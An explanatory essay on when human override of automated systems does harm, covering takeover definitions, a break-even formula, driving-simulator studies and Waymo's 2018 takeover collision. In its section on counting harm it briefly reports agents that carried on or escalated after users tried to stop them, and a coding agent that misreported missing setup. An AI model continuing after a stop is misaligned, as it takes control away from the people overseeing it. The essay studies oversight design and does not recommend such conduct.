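# When human override of an AI system causes harm

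## What an override is and how its harm can be measured

Human override, in the broad sense, is any human act that replaces what an automated system is doing or is about to do. The person may stop the system, correct it or do its work instead. For example, a driver may take the wheel from a self-driving car, or an office worker may halt an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating a browser or other software).

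The ability to override an AI system is often a good safeguard. But the person who steps in may misread the situation, or read it correctly and respond poorly, and either mistake can ruin a task that the system would have completed. Deciding whether and when people should override a given system therefore requires measurement.

### Stops, takeovers and handbacks

A stop halts the system and leaves the task undone. In a takeover, a person does the task instead of the system, and a handback then returns control to the system.

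SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, describes a car that drives itself in freeway traffic jams and comes upon a crash scene it cannot get past. The car alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and steers around the wreck. If the driver switches the automation on again further down the road, that is a handback. A passenger in a robotaxi without a steering wheel can neither take over the driving nor hand it back. At most, the passenger can pull an emergency lever, which stops the car on the shoulder if one is free and otherwise in the lane.

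ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that works through websites in a virtual browser, offers the same choices. According to OpenAI's help pages, the agent pauses when a task requires a login and prompts the user to take over the browser. The user types the password and returns control to the agent. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, lists this handback and a control for pausing or stopping the agent at any time.

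Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, studied 22 agent systems and drew nearly the same distinction between interrupting an agent and taking over its task environment or some of its steps. They note that even a plain interruption requires deciding whether the agent should abort or finish an action already in progress. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) favors interventions that let the AI resume its activity over the emergency stop, which ends the process. This difference matters considerably for measuring harm. If success means finishing the task, an emergency stop cannot save a failing run and causes any run that would have succeeded to fail, so its only benefit is the damage it prevents.

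### Takeover requests and the levels of driving automation

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the evidence on overrides mostly concerns Levels 2 to 4. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises, and the driver must notice trouble without waiting for an alert. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task under the conditions it was designed for. The person in the driver's seat need not monitor the road but must respond to a takeover request, the signal for a human to take control (SAE International's term is "request to intervene"). The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The time budget is the interval between the request and the moment the car would reach the hazard, and researchers can choose its length in a driving simulator.

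A Level 4 car can bring itself to a stable stop without help, so nobody has to take over, though manufacturers may still let people do so. SAE International's standard allows manufacturers to delay a takeover or rule it out to reduce the risk of a crash. For example, if a car is travelling at high speed in a convoy with small gaps, the system may leave the convoy before handing over control, since a human may not be able to drive safely so close to other vehicles. SAE International evidently thought that an override could be more dangerous than leaving the system in control.

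### Why supervisors take over badly

The classic account of the difficulty is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they regard the human as unreliable, then leave the human to handle whatever they could not automate, including emergencies.

Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output oscillate around the target. An operator who has lost this skill may cause such oscillations after taking over, and then be unable to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of the last correction. Bainbridge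 observes that the operator takes over when something is probably already wrong, and so needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people retrieve it well only if they use it often.

The supervisor also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor who must act at once has had no such preparation and decides, as Bainbridge puts it, "on the basis of minimum information". Instructing the supervisor to keep watching does not help much, because even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

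Human-factors researchers call this picture situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, let the system fail, and found that low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the automation was working. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* cites Endsley and Kiris for the combined loss of awareness and manual skill, but cautions that few studies had systematically compared degrees of automation and that their results were somewhat mixed. The mechanism is still plausible, though experiments must determine the size of the effect. A short time budget should make the effect worse, because people need time to build the missing picture.

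### Recoveries, disruptions and the break-even rate

Even a bad override does harm only if leaving the system alone would have gone better. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple method for making this comparison, which is to run the same N tasks once without overrides and once with them, then sort the outcomes. The paper's supervisor was a second language model rather than a person, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

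| | Fails with override | Succeeds with override |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without override** | A: failure either way | C: recovery |
| **Succeeds without override** | B: disruption | D: success either way |

B + D tasks succeed without overrides, and C + D succeed with them. Overrides change the number of successes by C − B, which is recoveries minus disruptions. Tasks that end the same way in both conditions don't affect this difference.

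To apply the result elsewhere one needs rates. Let p be the failure rate without overrides, (A + C)/N. The recovery rate r is the share of would-be failures that the override rescues, C/(A + C), and the disruption rate d is the share of would-be successes that it ruins, B/(B + D). Recoveries then make up p·r of all tasks and disruptions (1 − p)·d, so that

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

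This is positive when p·r > (1 − p)·d, or equivalently when p > d/(r + d). The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. When p is below it, the overrides do more harm than good, provided both kinds of error are equally serious.

A supervisor might rescue half of the tasks the system would fail (r = 50%) and ruin a tenth of those it would complete (d = 10%). If the system alone would fail 20 of 100 tasks, the overrides save 10 of these and ruin 8 of the other 80, so the success rate rises from 80% to 82%. Suppose the developer then improves the system until it would fail only 10 tasks in 100, and the supervisor's r and d stay the same. The overrides now save 5 tasks and ruin 9, so the success rate falls from 90% to 86%. The break-even failure rate is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, and below it these overrides ruin more tasks than they save.

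So a policy of overriding can go from helpful to harmful without anyone changing it. Vasudev and colleagues call the condition elementary, but they add evidence that deployed interventions could easily violate it. In one case, using an accurate predictor of failure lowered an agent's success rate by 26 percentage points.

The example holds the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d fixed while the system improves. If Bainbridge is right, this overestimates the supervisor, who gets less practice as failures become rarer. If the recovery rate fell to 40% and the disruption rate rose to 15%, the break-even rate would rise from 17% to 27%. Training could counteract this, and Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in it.

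### Deciding a single case

The break-even rate is a way to judge a policy over many tasks. A supervisor in the middle of one task has more information, and the stakes are seldom equal. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had located the file. The agent later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already seen it in the source. After the failed read, a supervisor could take control, check the agent's next claims more closely, or let it carry on.

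Write q for the chance that this run is failing, given what the supervisor sees. Let Lf be the loss from an uncorrected failure and Ld the loss from a disruption. Leaving the system alone has an expected loss of q·Lf. An override leaves q·(1 − r)·Lf from the failures that it does not cure and adds (1 − q)·d·Ld from the good runs that it spoils. The override is worth making when it lowers the total, that is, when

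q·r·Lf > (1 − q)·d·Ld.

If r and d are both 50% and the two losses are equal, the supervisor should step in once q, the probability of failure, exceeds 50%. If the loss from a failure is ten times the loss from a disruption, as it might be when a failure sends a payment to the wrong account and a disruption makes a report late, the threshold drops to 9%. If the loss from a disruption is ten times the loss from a failure, it rises to 91%. The same rule applies to a stop if r is the share of the damage that the stop prevents and d is 100%, since a stopped run does not finish.

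In the policy calculation, d is the share of all would-be successes that end up ruined, and most of those would-be successes may never have seen an override. A supervisor deciding whether to override a single run needs to know how often overriding ruins a good run. For that decision, both r and d must therefore come from cases in which the override is used.

The earlier example shows how large the gap can be. In one version of it, the supervisor overrides every failing run and saves half, but also overrides one good run in five and ruins half of those, which gives the disruption rate of 10%. With the improved system, which fails 10 tasks in 100, the supervisor overrides 10 failing runs and 18 good ones. If the supervisor has no further information, q is therefore 10/28, or 36%. With equal losses, using the policy-wide d of 10% in the inequality favours the override by 18% to 6%. Using the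 correct d of 50% gives a result against the override, 18% to 32%, consistent with the 5 runs saved and 9 ruined.

Better alarms raise q at the moment of acting, but they do not change the damage that a mistaken override does. *Learn then Bet* (2026), which offers statistical guarantees against false interventions in agent runs, notes that the chosen action's effect on the rest of the run depends on the application.

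The rule is still a simplification. It assumes that a failed rescue does no more harm than the original failure would have, which is doubtful for a driver who swerves into the next lane. It also ignores the demands on the supervisor's attention. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark in which one model supervises another in the simulated back office of an online shop, deducts five percentage points for every intervention, whatever its effect. A similar penalty is easy to add to the right-hand side of the inequality. Accounting for the option to wait is harder, because another minute of watching may make q more precise but may also use up the time in which an override could still work.

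### Why the harm is hard to count

All of these rates depend on the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the person had not intervened. Nobody observes that outcome after an override. If a driver brakes and no collision follows, the log does not show whether braking prevented one or interrupted a safe manoeuvre. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has simulated what its cars would have done if its test drivers had not taken over, but such simulations also depend on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved.

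Measurement is easier in software, because an experimenter can often run the same task twice, but the results can still differ by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds at random 60% of the time on any task. If it runs twice on 100 tasks with no supervisor, on average 24 tasks will fail the first time and succeed the second, and 24 will do the reverse. If the second run were naively treated as the overridden one, the table would correctly show a net change of zero, but it would also show a recovery rate of 60% and a disruption rate of 40%, both due entirely to chance.

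Canale and Soulis control for this with a placebo. They restore the simulated shop to its exact state before a chosen step, substitute the supervisor's action for the agent's, and let the same agent continue five times. For the placebo, they restore the state again, replay the agent's original action, and let it continue another five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so the supervisor gets no credit for recoveries the agent would have made anyway. They also include runs that were going to succeed and score false alarms by their actual effect, so an unnecessary intervention that does no damage incurs only the fixed penalty. The method requires an environment that can be restored to an earlier state, which a live inbox can't be once an email has been sent.

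Incident reports are a poor substitute where no experiment is possible. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 cases in which dealings between people and agents had gone wrong. In 42 of them, somebody recognised the problem but an attempted stop, override or transfer did not restore human control, and in 25 of those 42 the agent carried on or escalated while the user pushed back. This 6% share is not the rate at which overrides fail, because a collection of failures leaves out runs that needed no help and successful rescues, which give nobody a reason to file a report. It also mixes two cells of the table, since a task that the override ruined and a task that would have failed anyway both end as failures. Bainbridge encountered a similar problem in industrial plants, where some types of error were reported more readily than others and people disagreed about where an error had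 come from.

A missing override is easy to overlook, because a supervisor who never acts has a disruption rate of zero and looks harmless in any count of bad interventions. In the same collection of 695 cases, 152 involved a failure that went undetected. In one, an agent of the app-building service Lovable wrote a login check with its logic inverted, so that it blocked the users it should have admitted and admitted those it should have blocked. Nothing in the building and publishing process caught the error. More than 170 applications were published with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

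*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) measures omissions of this kind separately, as the probability that an agent acts alone on a task where support would have materially improved its output. A fair measure of the harm from overriding needs both this rate and the disruption rate, because a supervisor can nearly always lower one by letting the other rise.

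## Driving-simulator experiments on taking back control

Most of the evidence on takeovers comes from driving simulators, where researchers control when the automation disengages, how far away the hazard is and what the driver is doing at the time. Nobody gets hurt if the takeover goes badly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, nearly all of which used a simulator.

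All of those studies measured takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the driver's first control action. If the system gives no request, takeover time is measured from when the hazard appears. Fewer experiments measure takeover quality, which is how well the person drives after taking control. Quality matters more to whether an override causes harm, because a driver can take the wheel within a second and then steer into another car.

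### A standard experiment

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment whose design is typical of the field. Thirty-two BMW employees drove a full-size car mock-up on a motion platform along a simulated three-lane freeway. They first practised driving by hand, switching the automation on and off, and recognising the takeover request. In the test drive the automation steered, held the speed at up to 120 km/h and overtook slower vehicles.

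To get drivers to stop watching the road, the researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled for help. They also gave the drivers a visual search task on a tablet or on a screen in the centre console. The task ran for 30 seconds at a time, with a minute's break in between, and each driver was shown a graph of their score as motivation.

After about 14 minutes, while the driver was busy with the task, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. At the same moment the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing an accident in the driver's lane. Half of the drivers had five seconds before they would reach the accident and the other half had seven, which at 120 km/h is about 170 or 230 metres. They could brake to a stop or change to the middle lane, which the researchers had kept empty. The automation switched off as soon as they braked or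 steered.

To exclude accidental touches, the researchers counted an action only if the driver turned the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Cameras and an eye tracker recorded where the drivers looked. A separate group drove the same road by hand and met the same accident without a warning sound. After exclusions, 28 drivers remained in the automated condition and 13 in the manual one.

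| | Five-second budget | Seven-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean peak acceleration, drivers taking over | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Mean peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Peak acceleration combines braking with sideways force and indicates how close the tyres came to losing grip. Drivers who took over from the automation reached peaks two to three times as high as those of the manual drivers. In the five-second group, three drivers came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority of those taking over looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and Gold and colleagues note that a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision in either group.

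The experiment provides fairly thin evidence that less time makes takeovers worse, though it is often cited for that finding. The difference in acceleration between the two time budgets was not statistically significant, while both differences from manual driving were. The results better support the conclusion that drivers who had been away from the task drove more roughly than drivers who had not. After reacting, drivers with the seven-second budget had more time left for the manoeuvre than manual drivers with five seconds, but they still produced about twice the acceleration, so the extra time did not fully make up for not knowing what was on the road.

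### How quickly drivers respond

The 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled contain 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest times came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown, and the shortest came from tasks such as braking at a conspicuous red stop sign.

Some of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which makes it possible to estimate what changes the takeover time.

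| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

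The estimates for closed eyes and for audible requests rest on five or fewer studies each. The effect of the time budget has firmer support. Drivers who are given more time take longer to resume control, which complicates the use of takeover time as a measure of safety. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what drivers are able to do from what they are motivated to do. Someone with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers without time pressure take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure, depending on what else they are doing.

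The evidence on traffic is less consistent. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reproduces results from Körber and colleagues in which young drivers with no secondary task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Zhang and colleagues also found slower takeovers when other vehicles were present. But in a separate pooled analysis of 51 studies, each step up in traffic volume was associated with takeover times about 11% shorter, perhaps because drivers are more alert on a busy road. The same analysis linked urgent requests with longer takeover times, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Comparisons between studies can easily mislead because the studies differ in so many ways, so the direct comparisons in the table deserve more weight.

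Average takeover times also obscure the drivers who matter most for safety. The distribution has a long tail of slow responses, and drivers who never respond are usually left out of the average, which makes it too short. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer mean times also varied more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. But they say their analysis cannot support conclusions about the likelihood of crashes or which time budget is safe.

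Takeover times measured in simulators may also differ from those on real roads. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, less than half the simulator figure. A driver who knows that the crash is not real has less reason to hurry. But repetition shortens simulator times. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same driver went through several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time. On a real road, a driver may go months before the first takeover.

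### Why a fast takeover can still be a bad one

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016), in *Is take-over time all that matters?*, separated the speed of a takeover from its quality more cleanly than most studies. In their simulator, 79 participants wrote an email, read a news text, watched a video or, in a control group, had no task. All the drivers then had to resume control in four non-critical situations.

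Distracted drivers put their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the control group, and the distraction had little if any effect on when they first intervened. But those who had been reading or watching a video then strayed about 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that people return their hands to the wheel almost by reflex, but that distraction impairs their understanding of the situation, and that this understanding determines how well they drive.

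An error of nine centimetres is small in a lane more than three metres wide, and it had no harmful consequences in these scenarios. The result matters more as a warning about measurement, because an engineer who had recorded only the drivers' hands would have concluded that reading the news was harmless.

Crash data, although scarce, also suggest that two sets of drivers can take over equally fast on average but differ in how safely they do it. Of 36 simulator papers published between 2015 and 2020, all reported takeover times but only eight reported crashes. Sorting the experiments in those papers by design produces two groups with nearly the same mean takeover time, about 2.6 seconds, but significantly different crash rates. Experiments in the group with the higher crash rate more often required drivers to perform a secondary task.

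Across the 51 pooled studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder acceleration, more weaving within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Urgency could explain both the short times and the crashes, because a close hazard forces drivers to act quickly and leaves little room for error. The finding therefore does not mean that drivers should respond more slowly, and a design that lowers the average takeover time is not necessarily safer. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors, rather than trying to speed them up.

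The takeover also continues after the first control action. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) studied drivers on a test track and on public roads, in cars where a hidden person played the part of the automation. Everyone who experienced automated driving responded to the takeover requests. But for up to 15 seconds after a request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving. They glanced at the instrument cluster and elsewhere while they put their hands on the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet to the pedals, in an order that varied from person to person. Measuring only until the first touch of the wheel would have missed most of this period.

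Fifteen seconds is more than five times the average takeover time in the simulator studies. A driver may be formally in control for much of that time without being fully aware of what is happening on the road.

### How much time drivers need

A time budget must cover both the takeover itself and whatever the driver has to do next. Liang and colleagues call the second part the takeover buffer, so that

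time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

In a review of 11 experiments that tested particular time budgets for taking back control, the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Where the buffer could be calculated, the recommended budget left an average of 6.0 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. More than two-thirds of the recommended time was therefore for what comes after the driver's first action. The ten seconds that current international rules allow for a takeover from automated lane keeping would fit these averages, though averages are a poor guide to the slowest drivers.

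Few experiments report crash rates across a wide range of time budgets. Wan and Wu, whose work Liang and colleagues include, tested budgets of 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds. The probability of a crash levelled off near zero above ten seconds, and they considered ten seconds acceptable. Li, Wang and colleagues instead compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds after the driver had taken control. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions within their preset limit.

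The time drivers need to take back control depends on the situation. Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Researchers who recommend different time budgets are also often answering different questions. In a study by Yin and Pan, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15, but that is a judgement about comfort, not evidence that 15 seconds causes crashes.

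Liang and colleagues propose that a time budget can be too long. In their inverted U, the outcome of a takeover improves as the budget grows, peaks and then declines. The proposed relationship is qualitative, and they set out the experiments needed to fit a curve. Their measure of outcome also combines safety with the driver's comfort and the efficiency of traffic. On safety alone, the evidence they cite mostly suggests that the benefit of more time levels off, as Wan and Wu found. More time could still reduce safety if the request comes so early that the driver takes it for a false alarm and doesn't respond, a risk Huang and Pitts warn about.

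This gives some reason to adapt the time budget to the driver and the road, as Liang and colleagues favour. The car would predict how long the driver will need to take over, add a suitable buffer, and then decide when to ask. But the prediction has to be right for the slowest drivers, for whom errors are dangerous. Until such predictions prove reliable, it seems better to err on the side of more time, since the benefits appear to fall off gradually.

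### Drivers who watch the hazard and do nothing

A supervisor can also fail by not overriding. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in a real car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. The drivers supervised Level 2 automation, so they could not count on a takeover request. After 30 minutes of smooth driving, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation did not respond to.

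Of the 76 drivers for whom the paper gives a crash share, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a presentation from the carmaker Volvo, gives the same counts. With a sample of this size, the true share under the same conditions could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* attributes these crashes to what drivers expected. After half an hour in which the car had handled everything, they apparently saw the obstacle without understanding that they needed to act. Inattention in the usual sense does not explain the crashes, because the system's reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also told drivers about the system's limitations and their own responsibility.

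Some warning signs preceded this behaviour. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used recordings of the whole drive from 54 of these participants to develop an algorithm for predicting who would crash, based on three patterns of behaviour before the conflict. If these patterns hold up with new drivers, a car could detect a passive supervisor before an emergency occurs. But the 54 drivers all came from a single set of experiments and faced much the same event, so the algorithm's accuracy elsewhere is unknown.

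A milder version of the problem appears in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study that compared supervising drivers with manual ones. In all three hazards that developed fully, the supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and significantly closer in time to a collision. Most manual drivers had acted proactively. Unlike a manual driver, a supervisor has to wait long enough to judge whether the car will respond. Some of the delay may therefore be inherent in supervising, however attentive the driver is.

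Pipkorn's experiments suggest a remedy. When drivers received a takeover request before the same kind of event, nobody crashed. Besides alerting them, the request put them back in manual driving before the obstacle appeared, so they no longer had to decide whether the automation would deal with it. These drivers were also on call for the system rather than supervising it, so we can't credit the request with the whole improvement. Still, a drop from a substantial number of crashes to none is a large effect, and Pipkorn found it in real vehicles.

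Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays and poor interventions that simulator studies had reported after automated driving. According to the thesis, the difference probably comes from the test environment and from assumptions about what the automation can do. Many simulator experiments assume a system that detects the hazard only seconds before impact. The driver's task is much easier if the system can request a takeover earlier.

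### What the crash rates cannot show

Reported crash rates in the 2015–2020 simulator papers range from 0 to 60%. Four of the eight papers with crash figures reported no crashes. In one experiment, drivers who had looked little at the road collided in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for more watchful drivers. These rates do not measure the harm done by human override.

In most of these experiments, the researchers arrange for the automation to fail. An obstacle lies in the car's path, the car will not avoid it, and only the driver can prevent a collision. The failure rate p is therefore 100%, and the change in the success rate equals the recovery rate r. The disruption rate d cannot be calculated, because there are no trials in which the car would have avoided the collision on its own.

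In the test-track experiment with the car and the garbage bag, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object and 21 crashed. If all 76 would have hit it by doing nothing, the 55 are recoveries, the 21 are failures that the driver did not repair, and r is 72%. These figures don't show d, how often the same drivers would have interfered with a car that would have handled the situation itself. Depending on d, the break-even failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 58%, which is too wide a range to guide any policy.

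The crash rates need some care even as estimates of r. A crash count does not distinguish a gentle lane change from a violent swerve if neither ends in a collision. Gold and colleagues kept the neighbouring lane empty, so drivers who changed lanes without looking suffered no consequence. With traffic beside them, some might have turned an accident in their own lane into one that involved other people. On the other hand, an automated car on a real road need not drive on into the obstacle when its driver fails to respond. Pipkorn notes that international regulations require such a car to bring itself to a safe stop. If it could do so in time, a crash after a takeover would be a disruption, but it would count as a failed rescue in the simulator scenario.

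The comparison with manual driving shows that people drive worse just after taking over than when they have been driving all along, but it does not show whether the automation would have driven better or worse than either group.

Some of the experiments bear indirectly on disruptions. Zeeb and colleagues had drivers take over in situations that were not critical, and their lane-keeping was worse by a few centimetres. Pipkorn found that drivers who received a takeover request before the event generally drove and intervened about as well as in a baseline. These results suggest that a takeover at a quiet moment, with enough time, seldom ruins a drive that was going well. They provide much less evidence about the override people worry about, in which a driver who has misjudged the situation grabs the wheel in alarm.

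Drivers make that kind of judgement all the time on public roads, where there is no control condition. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with users of driving automation, several of whom described stepping in because of what they expected the car to do. One had switched on the automation near a railway crossing. The screen displayed the passing train as a line of trucks, the image vanished, and the car began to accelerate. The driver braked, which was surely sensible given what they knew, but nobody can say whether the car would have stopped by itself. Another participant said of an object in the road, "I would have hit that if I didn't take over." This may well be true, but it is the driver's own estimate of what would have happened, and people who have just intervened are not neutral judges of whether they needed to.

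A better experiment would mix hazards that the automation handles with others that look the same to the driver but that it fails to handle. The researchers would record what each driver does, then replay the scene without the intervention. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* already includes a pedestrian who approaches the road in the same way whether or not a hazard develops. Counting the interventions in the harmless version, and the collisions or hard stops that follow from them, would be a first step towards estimating d. Automatic emergency steering offers an even more direct test, because a startled driver who holds the wheel straight while the car swerves around an obstacle can defeat a manoeuvre that would have worked.

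Researchers running such a study would also have to choose how often the automation fails. If it fails half the time, drivers will learn to distrust it and intervene more than they would in a reliable car. If it fails as rarely as a good system does, the researchers will need many hours of driving to see any failures. Simulator studies have mostly avoided this dilemma by giving each driver a hazard that requires action, an efficient way to measure recoveries that can't measure disruptions.

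### What applies to software agents

Applying these driving experiments to someone who supervises a software agent is an inference, and a more plausible one for some findings than for others.

People who take over from a coding agent should also lack context, and the problem may be worse for them than for drivers. A driver who looks up can see much of the situation on the road. A person called in after an agent has worked for an hour sees changed files, and has to reconstruct which approaches the agent tried, what it assumed and which steps it left half done. Since distracted drivers with seven seconds to respond still drove more roughly than manual drivers with five, we should expect a supervisor who has just arrived to make mistakes that someone who had done the work from the start would not.

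People supervising AI agents also seem likely to respond before they understand the situation, because this problem depends little on anything specific to driving. Clicking a button to take control is at least as easy as putting one's hands on a wheel. A company that records how quickly its staff respond to an agent's requests for help would be measuring roughly what Zeeb and colleagues found that distraction did not affect. The company would learn more by checking what the person does in the following minutes.

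The drivers who watched an obstacle and did nothing resemble a supervisor who reads an agent's mistaken step, remembers that it has corrected such mistakes before and lets it continue. Reminders to pay attention may be of little use to such a supervisor, as they were to the drivers on the test track. A request that clearly states that the person must now decide would address the cause more directly. Sometimes the supervisor is right to wait, since an agent that has repaired its own errors may do so again. The car experiments do not show when waiting is right, because in them it was always wrong.

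Much of the rest is specific to vehicles. Peak acceleration and lane position have no equivalent in a spreadsheet, and the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds doesn't indicate how long it takes to understand a failed software installation. The time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds come from the distance to an obstacle at a given speed. An agent that edits documents can usually pause between steps for as long as an hour, with delay as the main drawback, so there is seldom a reason to make its supervisor act before reading the record of what it has done. But if events continue during the pause, as when an agent is trading in a market or has sent the first half of a batch of messages, the supervisor, like a driver, may have to act on incomplete information.

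## Waymo's test drivers: a 2018 collision and a year of simulated outcomes

On 19 October 2018, a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, took over from the car's software to avoid a collision but was then involved in a different one. Waymo later simulated the scene without the takeover and found that the software would not have hit anyone. If that is right, the takeover was a disruption. Most simulator experiments rule out this outcome because they make the automation fail.

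### The collision in Mountain View

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) any collision that causes damage, injury or death. Waymo gave its account of the 2018 collision on the DMV's standard form, the *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*.

On a clear morning, a Chrysler Pacifica minivan was driving itself west along El Camino Real at about 21 mph on a dry road. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car in the lane to the minivan's left began to move into the minivan's lane to get around the truck. The test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to change into the lane on the right. A motorcycle travelling at about 28 mph behind the minivan had just entered that lane to overtake. The motorcycle collided with the minivan's right rear corner, and the rider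 reported injuries and went to hospital.

The motorcycle was travelling 7 mph (about 3 metres per second) faster than the minivan. It had been behind the minivan until a moment earlier, so the right lane may well have looked empty when the driver last checked it. Waymo's chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* that the driver reacted quickly but did not see the motorcyclist. Most drivers in Gold and colleagues' simulator had also changed lanes without looking over their shoulder.

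According to Waymo, the software was tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle and had correctly predicted what each would do. In the company's simulation, the software avoided the collision by slowing the minivan and moving it slightly within its lane. This is plausible, since the minivan would have stayed out of the motorcycle's path. But Waymo ran the simulation itself and had an interest in the result. Its account doesn't include the distances or how far it assumed the merging car would have moved over. A Waymo manager signed the official report, so that isn't an independent check either.

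An earlier crash followed nearly the same course. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (Alambeigi, McDonald and Tankasala, 2020) quotes a report from 14 September 2016 about a self-driving car that was finishing a lane change from the right lane to the middle lane. A car from the left lane cut in just ahead of it. The test driver took over and quickly merged back to the right, where another vehicle hit the test car from behind.

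Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, list a Google crash on that date with matching damage and give the other vehicle's manoeuvres as the contributing factor. That is fair but incomplete, because the test car was leaving the lane where the collision happened until its driver steered back into it.

In three of the 26 accidents that Favarò and colleagues studied, the software detected the danger and began to brake, but the driver then took over and chose a different manoeuvre. They connect this with an earlier experiment in which drivers preferred steering and changing lanes to braking. Steering can avoid a hazard that is too close for braking, but the driver must have checked the space the car moves into. Favarò and colleagues had no simulation of what braking would have achieved, so it might not have prevented these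 three accidents either.

### Replaying a drive without the takeover

Estimating how often human takeovers cause harm requires estimating what would have happened without every takeover, including the uneventful ones, because a few striking crashes do not give a rate. Waymo did this for a year of driving around Phoenix, Arizona. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes the method.

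Each simulation started at the moment of disengagement. Waymo gave its driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few seconds. The company used the software version the car had been running at the time. A later version would have had an unfair advantage, because engineers had used these same disengagements to improve it.

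Waymo then compares the simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else. If the car never overlaps with another road user, the company counts no contact. An overlap does not prove that the car would have collided, because the recording shows how other people behaved around a car under human control. Schwall and colleagues describe, as an example, a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The test driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and resumes speed. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind, which never had to brake in reality, appears to drive through it.

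In such cases Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded path with one generated by a model of how a person would respond. The model includes a response time and limits on how hard someone can brake or swerve, and Waymo calibrated it on real collisions and near misses. If the two paths still meet, Waymo counts a simulated contact and estimates its severity from the speed and geometry of the impact.

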